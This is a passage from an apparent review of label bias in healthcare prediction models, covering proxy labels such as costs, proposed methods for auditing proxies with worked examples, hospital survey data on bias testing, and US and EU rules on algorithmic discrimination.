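Another approach keeps the biased label but limits what the model can learn from it. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked experts to list the criteria that should affect a decision. A language model then scored each case on those criteria, and a prediction model used only the scores as inputs.

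The researchers tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, with no health data. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which ran from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of up to 2.5 points each, and trained models on them.

Such documents are often converted into embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Embeddings of the applications revealed the applicant's gender almost perfectly, scoring 0.996 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. The model trained on them passed on nearly all of the bias, as the formula for label error predicts when the inputs reveal the group. At the highest level of bias, the top 20% of applicants included almost no women. Removing names, pronouns and similar clues lowered the gender score only to 0.81.

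The 396 written criteria reduced it to 0.62. Changing the gender in an application then had almost no effect on the prediction, even though the model had trained on biased labels. The selected applicants also had higher true scores and were more evenly divided by gender than those chosen by the other methods.

This protection weakens when the bias concerns one of the listed criteria. In another test, Isley and colleagues gave extra points to applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The criteria included the subject of study, so the model learned to favor those subjects, and the quality of the selected applicants fell as the bias grew.

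The same could happen in health care if a hospital listed the conditions that should count towards a place in a care programme but still trained the model on costs. The model would give too little weight to a condition that mainly affected people who received little treatment. The criteria would also depend on clinicians' records, which may omit diagnoses, whereas applicants to a master's programme supply most of the material themselves. The method might still help keep out inputs such as distance from a clinic, but researchers would need to test it on medical data with a more direct measure of illness.

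### The new label is also a proxy

Critics often object that these experiments replace one proxy with another. The number of chronic conditions, for example, leaves out undiagnosed illness.

Boeschoten and colleagues found some evidence that this count is also biased by race. In their model, Black and White patients with the same estimated health had different numbers of recorded conditions. The paper's text and table give opposite directions for these differences. The text's version is more plausible because White patients have higher costs at the same level of health in it, as in the 2019 audit. If that version is correct, White patients also had more recorded conditions at the same level of health, so the count would still understate Black patients' illness.

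The count can be a better label even so. The 2019 audit found lower spending on Black patients among people with the same number of recorded conditions. If doctors also fail to record some of Black patients' conditions, the two errors add up, as in this invented example:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True number of conditions | 10 | 10 |
| Recorded conditions | 9 | 8 |
| Spending per recorded condition | $1,000 | $800 |
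| Total costs | $9,000 | $6,400 |

Counting recorded conditions makes group B look 11% less ill than group A, while using costs makes it look 29% less ill. Changing the label from costs to conditions therefore removes most of the error, but still leaves group B at a disadvantage. But if doctors recorded conditions more fully in group B, as they did for anaemia among non-white participants in UK Biobank, the new label could overcorrect.

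Reported pain can be biased too. Two people with the same damage may rate their pain differently because of stress, expectations or how they use the scale. The knee study is partly protected against this because its network was given only X-rays. If stress raises one group's pain scores but leaves no trace in the image, the network can learn the difference only by detecting the group or something associated with it. A model that also used the patient's address or insurance could learn it much more easily.

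### Need and benefit

A label that measures illness perfectly could still choose the wrong patients for a programme, because the sickest people are not always those whom the programme helps most. Suppose a health system can offer 100 places to either of two kinds of patient:

| | Very ill | Moderately ill |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis without the programme | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of a crisis with the programme | 58% | 25% |
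| Crises prevented by 100 places | 2 | 15 |

A model trained on illness would choose the very ill patients, and the programme would prevent 13 fewer crises than it could have.

The best-known trial of care management for very ill patients found no benefit on its main measure. The Camden Coalition in New Jersey sends teams of nurses, social workers and community health workers to help people who have repeatedly been in hospital. In a trial published in 2020, Amy Finkelstein and colleagues randomly assigned 800 patients to this programme or to usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the patients in the programme and 61.7% of those in usual care had returned to hospital. Admissions fell sharply in both groups, by about the same amount. People tend to qualify for such programmes when their health is at its worst, and many would have had fewer admissions afterwards anyway.

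The trial weakens any claim that more programme places for Black patients would automatically improve their health. But it tested one programme, and its main outcome was readmission, which may rise when patients get better access to care. The result is also no reason to go back to predicting costs instead of illness, because the Camden programme selected people who had both repeated hospital stays and at least two chronic conditions.

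Developers could instead train models to predict benefit, the difference between a patient's expected outcome with the programme and without it. A randomised comparison is the best way to estimate this, as with Waymark's outreach, but trials are often too small to give reliable estimates for each kind of patient.

A measure of benefit can also carry label bias. If a health system measured the programme's benefit only by the money it saved, the programme would appear to fail patients who had previously received too little care, because it would help them get tests and treatment that cost money. These patients might actually benefit the most.

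Knee replacement relieves pain, but Pierson and colleagues note that no trial has shown that its benefit depends on how the X-ray looks. It is therefore unknown whether patients with a high network score but a low grade from radiologists would gain as much from surgery as those who now have it.

None of the experiments with new labels followed patients whose care changed as a result. Retraining on old records shows which patients a model would choose. Synthetic records are weaker evidence of this because they only imitate real patients. The knee study adds evidence about a possible cause of pain, but not about the results of treating it. To learn whether a new label improves health, researchers could randomly assign clinics to use the old score or the new one, then compare deaths, pain or blood pressure among all patients eligible for selection. Comparing only the patients each score selected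 would be misleading because the two groups would differ in health from the start.

### What a better label leaves in place

In a commentary published alongside the 2019 audit, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin connected the algorithm's results to the history behind its data, including segregated hospitals, racist medical teaching and unequal insurance. On this view, Black patients' lower costs reflect how the health system treats them, and a better label can correct the score without changing that treatment.

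The criticism is right about the limits of the experiments. Retraining the cost model changes who gets a place in a programme, but it does not create more places or make it easier for anyone to see a specialist. In the knee data, Black patients' odds of having surgery were 22% lower than other patients', and their odds of taking opioids were about twice as high. A new severity score might lead some surgeons to operate, but patients would still need a way to pay for the operation and time off work to recover.

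A fairer score can also lead to unfair decisions. Grote and Keeling describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people judged criminal defendants using a risk score. Seeing the score led participants to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. Grote and Keeling know of no similar study in health care, but they consider the same effect plausible when clinicians grade knee pain. They argue that researchers should judge fairness by the final diagnosis or treatment, not by the score alone. They would even accept a model that is more accurate for a disadvantaged group, as long as clinicians make fair decisions with it.

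However, the structural criticism does not justify keeping a flawed label. Hospitals that already use scores to allocate places in a programme can change the label much sooner than a country can reform its insurance system, and patients who are wrongly ranked today would gain from the change if the programme works. A new label can also provide evidence for wider reform. For example, if Black patients' knee pain comes from damage that the standard grade misses, the gap in surgery is evidence of undertreatment, even though it may look justified when doctors attribute the pain to stress.

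## Proposed checks for a proxy, and what testing them has shown

Researchers have proposed several ways to check a proxy label for flaws. Most compare the label, or a model trained on it, with a second measurement that is closer to what the developers want to know.

### Comparing groups at the same score

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, turned the method of the 2019 cost audit into steps that a hospital or insurer can follow:

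1. Ask what decision the algorithm informs, and write down what an ideal algorithm would predict for that decision.
2. Find out which recorded variable the algorithm actually predicts.
3. Choose the groups to compare and a reference measure, which is a second, more direct measurement of the intended outcome.
4. Sort patients by score into tenths or hundredths, and plot the average reference measure at each level separately for each group.
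5. Test the difference between the groups at the score where the decision changes, such as the top 2%.

The second step can be difficult. In the playbook's example, users of a "risk engine" say only that it predicts risk, so the auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts next year's costs. Other mismatches are easier to spot. A clinic that uses a model to predict missed appointments wants to know who will choose not to come, but the label also counts patients who had no way to get there.

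The decision also determines what to compare. Places in a care programme are few and expensive, so it matters most whether patients with the same score have the same need. In an emergency department, a quick first assessment costs little and a missed heart attack may be fatal, so the share of critical cases missed matters more. At one academic medical centre, Obermeyer and colleagues asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, then looked for those conditions in the records. The existing triage scale identified these conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients, though the playbook gives no figures.

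Making the same plot for the label helps to locate a fault:

| Label at the same score | Reference measure at the same score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | No sign of bias |
| Equal | Different | The label or the reference measure is biased |
| Different | Equal or different | The model predicts its own label unevenly, so a label problem is hard to isolate |

The 2019 algorithm belongs in the second row because costs matched across racial groups at each score, but illness did not. The plots alone could not show which of the two measures was flawed. The researchers concluded that it was costs because they had other evidence that Black patients receive less care for the same illness.

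The check needs scores, a reference measure and each patient's group. If race is missing from the records, the playbook suggests estimating it from surnames and addresses, which works better for group averages than for individuals. The 2019 audit is the main published test of the approach. Obermeyer and colleagues say they have since used the approach with dozens of organisations and that a wrong target is the most common fault they find, but they give no data for most of those cases.

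### Why accuracy by group is not enough

Developers more often report a model's accuracy separately for each group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that these figures can mislead even when the labels are right. In this invented example, a model knows every patient's exact risk and flags anyone above 20%:

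| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 30% risk | 500 | 100 |
| Patients with a 5% risk | 500 | 900 |
| Expected cases | 175 | 75 |
| Expected cases among flagged patients | 150 | 30 |
| Share of cases caught | 86% | 40% |

The model estimates these risks as well as any model could. It looks far worse for group B because that group has fewer high-risk patients, so a larger share of its cases comes from people who seemed unlikely to fall ill.

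Pfohl and colleagues propose a fairer comparison. They weight the whole population so that its mix of patients matches the group's, then calculate accuracy again. If the population here had group B's mix, the model would also catch 40% of the population's cases, so the mix explains the whole difference. In simulations, the method behaved as the theory predicted, and the researchers also applied it to US census survey data on income and public health insurance. But the method can miss a bad model that fits the data equally poorly for similar patients in both groups, because matching the patients makes the difference disappear.

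None of this helps with a flawed label, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose doctors record only half of group B's cases, whatever the patient's risk. The same model would still appear to catch 40% of the group's cases, and nothing in the test would show that the other half existed.

Most fairness measures depend on the recorded outcome, so they are less reliable when that outcome is a flawed label. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 measures in 42 papers, and 48 of the measures depend on the recorded outcome. Where the labels may encode unequal access to care, Matos and colleagues prefer measures that ignore the outcome, such as whether the model flags the same share of each group.

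If one group is sicker, a perfectly accurate model will fail a test that requires it to flag an equal share of each group. A biased model can also appear to favor a group it disadvantages, as the 2019 algorithm would have if judged only by the share of Black patients it flagged. A stricter version of the test, which compares the share flagged among patients with the same other illnesses, is more useful, but it needs a trustworthy record of those illnesses, which amounts to a reference measure.

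### Comparing candidate labels on a small sample

AEquity is a method for choosing between labels before anyone trains the final model. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, describe a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

1. Draw a small sample with equal numbers of patients from each group, and attach every candidate label to each patient.
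2. For one label, take the patients of one group in one category, such as Black patients whom the label marks as high-risk.
3. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them, on growing numbers of these patients. Record how the reconstruction error falls.
4. Use the curvature of that line to estimate how many patients the network needs to learn the pattern. The result is on a logarithmic scale, where one extra point means twice as many patients.
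5. Repeat this for the other groups and labels, and choose the label with the smallest difference between groups.

The idea is that a good label should pick out similar patients in each group, and that similar patients should be about equally hard for a model to learn from.

The researchers tried this on 1,024 patients from the public version of the 2019 audit's data. Among high-risk patients, total costs gave a difference of 0.47 between Black and White patients, meaning one group needed about 1.4 times as many patients as the other. Avoidable costs also gave a significant difference. For the number of active chronic conditions, the 95% interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so there may have been no difference. This agrees with the 2019 audit's choice of label. Among low-risk patients, all three labels showed significant differences, with the smallest for chronic conditions.

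AEquity is easier to apply because it needs no reference measure, but it measures whether patients' data look alike, not whether the label matches their needs. In an experiment using a US national health survey, the difference it measured between Black and White participants was 1.00 when the label was death within one year and 0.60 when it was death within five years, so the five-year label scored better. But deaths within one year are presumably recorded about as reliably as deaths within five, so the larger difference more likely reflects who dies early than an error in the label.

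The method could also miss a real error. If doctors overlooked 30% of the cases in one group at random, the cases they caught would still resemble all the true cases in that group, so comparing patients marked as ill might not reveal the error.

Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity can't identify the cause of a difference, and that a team that finds a distorted label must then obtain better labels. They did not test chest X-ray labels for bias because they had no better labels to use. The method is therefore more useful for ranking candidate labels than for approving one. The cost data are also an easy test because the answer was already known.

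### What a reference measure has to satisfy

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, set out five groups of tests to run before a hospital deploys a model. One group, called Equity, compares the model's scores with a measure of clinical need. That measure must meet three conditions:

- It does not depend on the training label or on the data used to construct the label.
- A clinician could defend it as tracking need, not the use of services.
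- It comes from outside the data that feed the model.

The framework then applies two thresholds. The rank correlation between scores and need, which is 1 when both rank patients in the same order, should be at least 0.70. In every group, the average score should also be within 0.10 of the average need, with both on a scale from 0 to 1.

When the researchers applied the first threshold to several datasets, the result depended heavily on the measure they chose:

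| Data | Correlation with the recorded outcome | Correlation with another measure |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients | 0.73 | 0.60 (count of other illnesses) |
| Hospital stays of people with diabetes | 0.15 | 0.76 (number of inpatient stays) |
| US health survey, 2023 | 0.37 | 0.72 (self-rated health) |

In each row, one measure passes and the other fails, so Bellibatlu and colleagues don't let the Equity result block deployment. They treat a change of verdict as a sign that the team should find a better measure of need. The researchers acknowledge that all three alternatives in the table were also inputs to the models, which breaks the framework's conditions. The tests therefore show why an independent measure is necessary, but they don't show how well the check works with one.

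The three conditions prevent a circular test, in which a model is judged against the data used to build it, but they don't ensure that the second measure is fair. RISED lists nurses' urgency scores among its good examples, although the Kaiser Permanente audit found a racial gap in them. A model with the same gap would match those scores and pass the test.

A model can also meet both thresholds and still produce a large disparity. In the formal account, a proxy that read 0.3 standard deviations too low in group B gave group A twice as many places in a programme for the top 3% of patients. A model that predicted this proxy perfectly would correlate with need at about 0.99. If the standard deviation of need were 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, group B's average score would be only 0.06 too low, so the model would pass both tests. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe the thresholds as starting values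 that users should adjust. A hospital with few places would need much stricter ones, and should compare the groups among patients near the cut-off instead of among all patients.

### Checklists and disparity signatures

Reviewers can complete a checklist without patient data. They read a model's documentation and answer set questions, including whether the prediction target is a suitable proxy. A hospital can therefore use a checklist before it buys a model. Reviewers using the readmission checklist flagged doubtful targets, but they could not use it to estimate the size of any bias. The answers also depend on what reviewers already know. A reviewer who is unaware that nursing homes fail to report many falls might approve a model trained on the homes' own reports.

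Disparity signatures check for information lost when a developer reduces a patient's history to a single value. An analyst compares the signature, which is the day-by-day gap between two groups' use of a service, with the gap in the proposed label. If the signature is far from zero but the label shows no difference, the label has discarded a disparity. The same approach would suit a 30-day readmission label, which treats returns on day 2 and day 29 alike and counts a return on day 31 as a success.

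The analyst needs dated records but no second measure. But the dates can't show whether a patient wanted the service or whether staff failed to report an event. Chance is also a problem because much of the variation between hospitals in the hospice studies could have been noise. To check for this, the analyst can shuffle the group labels among a hospital's patients a thousand times and count how often a signature as large as the real one appears.

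### Measuring a random sample directly

The most direct check is to choose patients at random and measure the intended outcome in the same way for all of them, whether or not a doctor suspected anything. The comparison of UK Biobank's blood tests with family doctors' records was close to this, although the participants were volunteers rather than a random sample. This check can reveal the size and direction of a label error. The direction can be unexpected, as it was for anaemia in UK Biobank.

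The number of people a hospital has to test depends on how common the condition is. If records miss around 30% of sick people, the hospital needs about 330 sick people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the groups in the share missed. If 5% of people have the condition, that means testing about 6,600 people per group.

One organisation that worked with Obermeyer and colleagues found a cheaper way to look for undiagnosed diabetes. It trained a model only on patients who had had a blood sugar test, used the model to score everyone else, and planned to send home-testing kits to those with the highest scores. In early results, the model disproportionately picked out people of color and residents of lower-income neighbourhoods.

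Sending test kits to people with high scores is an efficient way to find missed cases, but it can't show how many exist among people with low scores. If untested patients differ from tested ones in ways the records omit, the model may give low scores to the people who are most important to find. Analysts could estimate the number of missed cases among low scorers by also sending kits to a random sample of them, provided they weight each result to account for the person's chance of receiving a kit.

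A random sample can still be biased if one group refuses the test more often. Random sampling also doesn't correct errors in the instrument, so a hospital that checked oxygen levels with pulse oximeters would still get less accurate readings for people with darker skin.

### Audits that fail without a warning

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) studied how audits can fail. They simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases, three times over, so that they would know what was wrong with each dataset. They added no fault to some datasets, and in others they distorted certain inputs for a disadvantaged group or flipped about 40% of uninsured patients' labels.

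Their audit used two tests to tell these faults apart. One replaced the suspect inputs with values typical of a better-off group and measured how much the predictions changed. The other checked whether predictions and labels disagreed more in one group than in others. The audit compared both results with those from a matched dataset that had no added fault, and it identified the situation correctly in all 144 cases.

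The researchers then had the audit examine the wrong inputs. All 48 of these cases had a fault in the inputs, but the audit identified none of them. It reported no material disparity in 36 cases and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12. Its output gave no indication that it had examined the wrong inputs. The audit's rule allowed only one answer, so when the researchers added both faults at once, it attributed the disparity to the model in 21 cases and to the labels in 27.

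The perfect score would be hard to repeat in a hospital, which has no matched copy of its patient data without the fault. The test for label errors is also designed to detect random flips, which make labels hard to predict, whereas a systematic error can be easy to predict. Costs in the 2019 audit were biased, yet the algorithm predicted them about equally well for Black and White patients, so a test based on disagreement between predictions and labels would probably have missed the bias.

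A check can also miss disparities when groups are small. Roy and colleagues compared error rates across 15 characteristics, such as age, race and insurance. For age, the largest gap between groups averaged 11 percentage points and was not statistically significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had so few cases that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. In 12 of the 15 comparisons, the observed gap was too small for the test to detect reliably.

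Roy and colleagues recommend that every audit state the number of cases in the smallest group, the smallest gap it could detect and the inputs it examined. This takes almost no effort and lets a reader tell whether an audit that found no disparity could have detected one. The data were simulated, so the failure rates don't apply to real hospitals, but small groups limit what an audit can detect there too.

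A hospital that checks only calibration can also miss a growing gap in error rates. Adjusting the models' probabilities separately for each insurance group improved calibration in 33 of 48 cases, but it widened the gap in error rates in 28 and narrowed it in only 19.

### When the second measure shares the flaw

The main objection to all of these checks is that the reference measure may share the label's bias, which would make the label look sound. The Milliman test may be an example, since its data on both costs and conditions came from insurance claims.

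One option is to check a proxy against other measures, as the 2019 researchers did when they compared the count of conditions with test results. According to the playbook, however, even blood pressure is available only for patients who turn up. Agreement between measures is much more convincing when they would fail for different reasons, as with a diagnosis code, a home blood test and a patient's own account, than when they all require a clinic visit.

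Another option is to use an outcome that does not depend on contact with a doctor, such as death. RISED recommends linking hospital records to later deaths. This avoids most recording errors, but deaths are rare in many programmes. To detect a difference between death rates of 2% and 3%, a hospital would need about 3,800 patients with similar scores in each group. Deaths also depend on the treatment patients receive after they are scored, so if one group gets worse care, more of its members may die even if both groups were equally ill at the start. Death rates also don't measure pain, disability or whether doctors followed a patient's wishes.

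A third check is to calculate how wrong the reference measure would have to be to change the conclusion. In the 2019 audit, Black patients at the cut-off had an average of 4.8 recorded conditions and White patients had 3.8. For false records to account for the whole gap, about a fifth of the Black patients' recorded conditions would have to be false, and none of the White patients'.

A result of "no difference" is much easier to overturn. In Milliman's test, the highest-scoring Black patients had 21.5 conditions and the highest-scoring White patients had 21.7. If the claims missed 10% of Black patients' conditions and none of White patients', which is plausible, the true figures would be 23.9 and 21.7, a gap of about 10%.

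Sensitivity analysis still requires someone to decide which errors are plausible. Hospitals can estimate the range of errors from a direct sample, but many will have to use figures from other populations. These checks are therefore better at detecting a bad label than at confirming that a label is sound.

### Vetting "any hospice use" before training

Suppose a health system wants a model to identify patients with advanced cancer who need an earlier conversation about hospice. A developer proposes "any hospice use before death" as the label because the claims data already include it. The team could check the label as follows. All figures in this example are invented.

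1. **State the intended outcome and the decision.** The team wants to find patients who would like to discuss hospice and haven't had the chance. Staff plan to approach those with the least predicted hospice care. The label doesn't record what patients wanted or what anyone offered them, so the team keeps it only as a candidate. If the team can't agree on whether a high or low score should prompt a conversation, it should stop here.

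2. **Check who has a label.** Only patients who have died have a complete record of hospice use, but staff will apply the model to living patients. The team therefore starts from the date of a metastatic cancer diagnosis and follows everyone from that point. If many patients are still alive when the data end, the team waits for longer follow-up.

3. **Look for lost timing.** In each group, 60% of the patients who died had entered hospice. The disparity signature shows that group A typically entered 60 days before death and group B entered 3 days before, and shuffled data almost never produce such a large difference. The team rejects "any hospice use" and takes days in hospice as the next candidate. It also examines hospitals separately where numbers allow, since opposite patterns can cancel out.

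4. **Choose a reference measure.** Palliative care codes come from the same claims, and families' ratings can be higher in a group whose wishes doctors followed less often. Death can't help, because the question is what happened before it. The team decides to interview living patients, using interviewers from outside the care team, and to ask whether anyone has explained hospice and whether they would like to discuss it. If it can't afford interviews, it does not use the label to allocate help.

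5. **Compare the groups at the same score.** The team trains a trial model on days in hospice and interviews 330 randomly chosen patients from each group with scores near the cut-off. It has decided in advance to reject the label if the groups clearly differ by more than 10 points. In group A, 30% want a conversation they haven't had, compared with 48% in group B. The gap is 18 points, with a 95% interval from about 11 to 25, so the team rejects days in hospice as well. An interval that included 10 would have meant more interviews.

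6. **Test the answer against errors in the interviews.** For the true gap to be below 10 points, more than a sixth of the "yes" answers in group B would have to be wrong, and the team finds that unlikely. If both groups had answered 30%, the team would have had more to worry about. Had a quarter of the people in group B who wanted a conversation not felt able to say so, the true figure would have been 40%. The team would then have repeated some interviews with people the patients trusted before accepting the label.

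7. **Decide what to do instead.** With enough interviews, the patients' answers could themselves become the label, although the team would have to check who declined to take part. It could also offer the conversation to every patient with metastatic cancer, which requires more staff time but no model.

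## Surveys of practice and the rules on checking

A hospital that buys a model can run some of these checks itself or ask the developer for the results. The best evidence on how many do so comes from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. The US government funds the survey, and hospitals' chief information officers usually answer it.

### How many hospitals test for bias

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI through their electronic records, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Predictive AI here means any model that gives patients a risk score or sorts them into categories. Of the hospitals that used these models, 74% had tested at least a few for bias on their own data, and 57% had tested all or most. Another 21% did not know, which leaves about 5% that had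 tested none.

Nong and colleagues' study of the 2023 survey led to reports that fewer than half of hospitals check for bias, a figure the University of Minnesota gives as 44%. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues also report 44% for 2023, but they count only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models. Including hospitals that had tested some or a few raises the share to 73%. The share of hospitals doing any testing therefore barely changed in a year, but more of them tested most of their models.

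| Hospitals in 2024 | Used predictive AI | Of those, tested all or most models for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 31% |
| Part of a larger system | 86% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 50% |
| Urban | 81% | 61% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 43% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 55% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% |

The gap in testing between hospitals in larger systems and independent hospitals widened from 2023 to 2024. The share that tested all or most models rose from 46% to 62% among hospitals in larger systems, but only from 30% to 31% among independent hospitals. Healthcare Dive reports that, in the 2023 data, hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models were also more likely to test.

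However, independent hospitals also use fewer models. In 2024, about a quarter of all independent hospitals used predictive AI and either had not tested most of it or did not know whether they had, compared with about a third of all hospitals in larger systems.

Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and about half of hospitals did not respond, although the researchers weighted the results to adjust for non-response. If a chain tests a model once at its headquarters, each of its hospitals can report the test. This may partly explain the high figure among for-profit hospitals.

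In 2025, 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI and 69% used predictive AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The 69% isn't comparable with the 71% for 2024, because for 2025 the researchers included AI outside the electronic record and counted hospitals that did not know whether they used predictive AI as non-users. Fifty-nine percent of hospitals used AI to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care, a task close to that of the algorithm in the 2019 audit. Hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were 6 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, after the researchers adjusted for size, ownership and other characteristics. The paper has no results on bias testing.

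### What the survey counts as a bias test

The survey has one question about testing predictive models for bias. The only example it gives is checking for equal false-positive rates across patients who differ by race, condition or other factors, and the American Hospital Association (2026) kept this wording in the latest version. No question covers what a model was trained to predict or whether that is a suitable proxy. The closest question is about the share of tools for which the hospital has information on development, testing and intended use.

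Such a test counts false positives against the label, so it can lead a hospital to make a disparity worse. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. In each group, a model flags all 100 ill patients and 45 healthy ones, so the true false-positive rate is 5% in both. If doctors recorded 90 of the illnesses in group A but only 60 in group B, the test would show rates of 6% and 9%. A hospital that trusted this result would adjust the model to flag fewer patients in group B, where doctors already miss more illness.

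The 57% is therefore an upper limit on the share of hospitals that check the labels of most of their models, and the true share is probably much lower. For example, a hospital that compared the 2019 algorithm's scores with later costs could truthfully have reported that it tested for bias.

Many hospitals don't choose the label. Among those using predictive AI, 80% get at least some of it from their electronic records supplier. The survey also leaves out insurers, which use similar models. The association could learn more by asking hospitals how many of their models they know the label for.

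### The US rule on discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform law of 2010, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. An HHS rule (Federal Register, 2024) applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". These include software and non-automated tools such as triage flowcharts, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*.

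The general ban could cover a flawed label, because it applies to discrimination through a tool, whichever part of the tool causes it. Hospitals also have a more specific duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

This duty depends on a model's inputs, not its label. The 2019 algorithm left out race but used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to identify it. A model with none of the listed inputs would fall outside the duty even if its label were badly biased. The rule also doesn't prescribe a test, so a hospital could compare a tool's accuracy across groups and argue that it had made a reasonable effort.

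Hospitals had to comply by May 2025. The American College of Radiology noted at the time that HHS had removed several compliance resources from its website and undergone a major reorganisation, which made its enforcement plans less clear. In June 2026, HHS gave notice that a court had struck down parts of the 2024 rule. The court removed only provisions that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity, according to PolicyRisk's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule*. The section on decision support tools therefore remains in force.

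Another change may matter more for label bias. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. In 2026, HHS issued a final rule that stops using disparate impact as a test of discrimination under Title VI (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm.

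Label bias is usually unintentional. If a developer used costs as a label because the data were easy to obtain, intent to discriminate would be hard to prove. Section 1557 is a separate law, but its ban on race discrimination comes from Title VI, so the change could also weaken Section 1557 claims about biased tools.

### Disclosure by software developers

A 2023 US rule known as HTI-1 requires government-certified health-record software to give users information about a predictive tool's inputs, intended scope and performance, and about what its developers did to make it fair. Developers must also supply measures of fairness, such as performance by demographic group, and a schedule for monitoring bias. This summary comes from *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues, 2026).

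These disclosures could help a hospital notice a flawed label. If the performance figures describe how well a tool predicts annual costs, the hospital can ask why it is using the tool to find sick patients. But none of the listed items requires the developer to justify the label, and performance by group is usually measured against that same label.

Alu and colleagues created 1,000 synthetic patients in which men were less likely to be readmitted than equally sick women, then trained two kinds of model to predict readmission. They compared the share of readmitted men that each model identified with the share of readmitted women. The gap was a statistically significant 26 percentage points for a logistic regression and a non-significant 5.5 points for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). Both models had learned from the same skewed outcome, but a developer who chose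 the random forest could have reported no significant bias.

In December 2025, the federal office responsible for the disclosure requirements proposed no longer requiring this information, often called a model card, to reduce the burden on developers. In November 2026, Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* still described federal requirements as narrowing.

### The EU AI Act

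The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with labels more directly. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and emergency triage tools. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. They must also address their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. A developer who used costs to represent need would therefore have to address that assumption, which gives an assessor a reason to question it.

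The Act does not specify how developers should look for bias. Ceccon and colleagues argue that such vague requirements leave developers unsure how to comply. They also note that laws and standards treat representation in the data as central, although false labels often did more damage in their experiments.

Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile", a set of measurements for underrepresentation, label bias and inputs that reveal a person's group. Developers can calculate it easily because it requires no outside information. Without that information, though, they can't establish that a label is sound, even if the profile shows no problem.

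These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, at the latest.

### Expert guidance

Expert guidance in the United States addresses flawed labels more clearly than US law does. After a letter from Congress in 2020 about racial bias in clinical algorithms, AHRQ commissioned a review of the evidence. AHRQ and the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities then convened a nine-member panel, which published its principles in *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias* (Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues, 2023).

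The panel defines an unbiased algorithm as one that gives the same score only to patients with the same basic needs. The 2019 algorithm fails this test. The panel's five principles are:

1. Promote equity at every stage of an algorithm's life.
2. Make algorithms and their use transparent and explainable.
3. Involve patients and communities throughout, and earn their trust.
4. Identify fairness problems and trade-offs explicitly.
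5. Hold people and organisations accountable for fair outcomes.

The first stage is deciding what problem the algorithm should solve, so the principles apply before anyone chooses a label. The principles are not binding, and a hospital that adopts the panel's definition still needs a way to measure patients' needs. The evidence review found limited research on the subject, which made the views the panel heard from experts, patients and the public especially important.

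In England, the NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent body, published a paper on AI in September 2026 after a meeting of experts and organisations in July. The announcement, *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026), calls for patients from diverse communities to be involved early. Bone (2026) reports in *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body* that the Observatory also wants anti-racism requirements to be mandatory across AI.

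Involving patients early could help developers find flawed labels. Patients may know, for example, that people in their area miss appointments because there is no bus. But developers would have to ask patients specifically about what the model predicts, and a general commitment to racial equity doesn't guarantee that they will.

Runquist addresses the leaders who decide which AI tools US health systems buy. Runquist proposes that these leaders set up governance before deploying a tool, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work and make disparities visible. The proposals come with sample contract clauses and a checklist to complete before buying a tool. Runquist acknowledges that most of the evidence concerns bias against Black patients and that the evidence on other groups has gaps.

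Contracts could become more important if federal requirements weaken. A large health system could refuse to buy a model unless the developer identified the label and showed how it relates to patients' needs, but a small hospital has less bargaining power. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small systems and for safety-net systems, which treat many poor or uninsured patients.

### Whether checks should be mandatory

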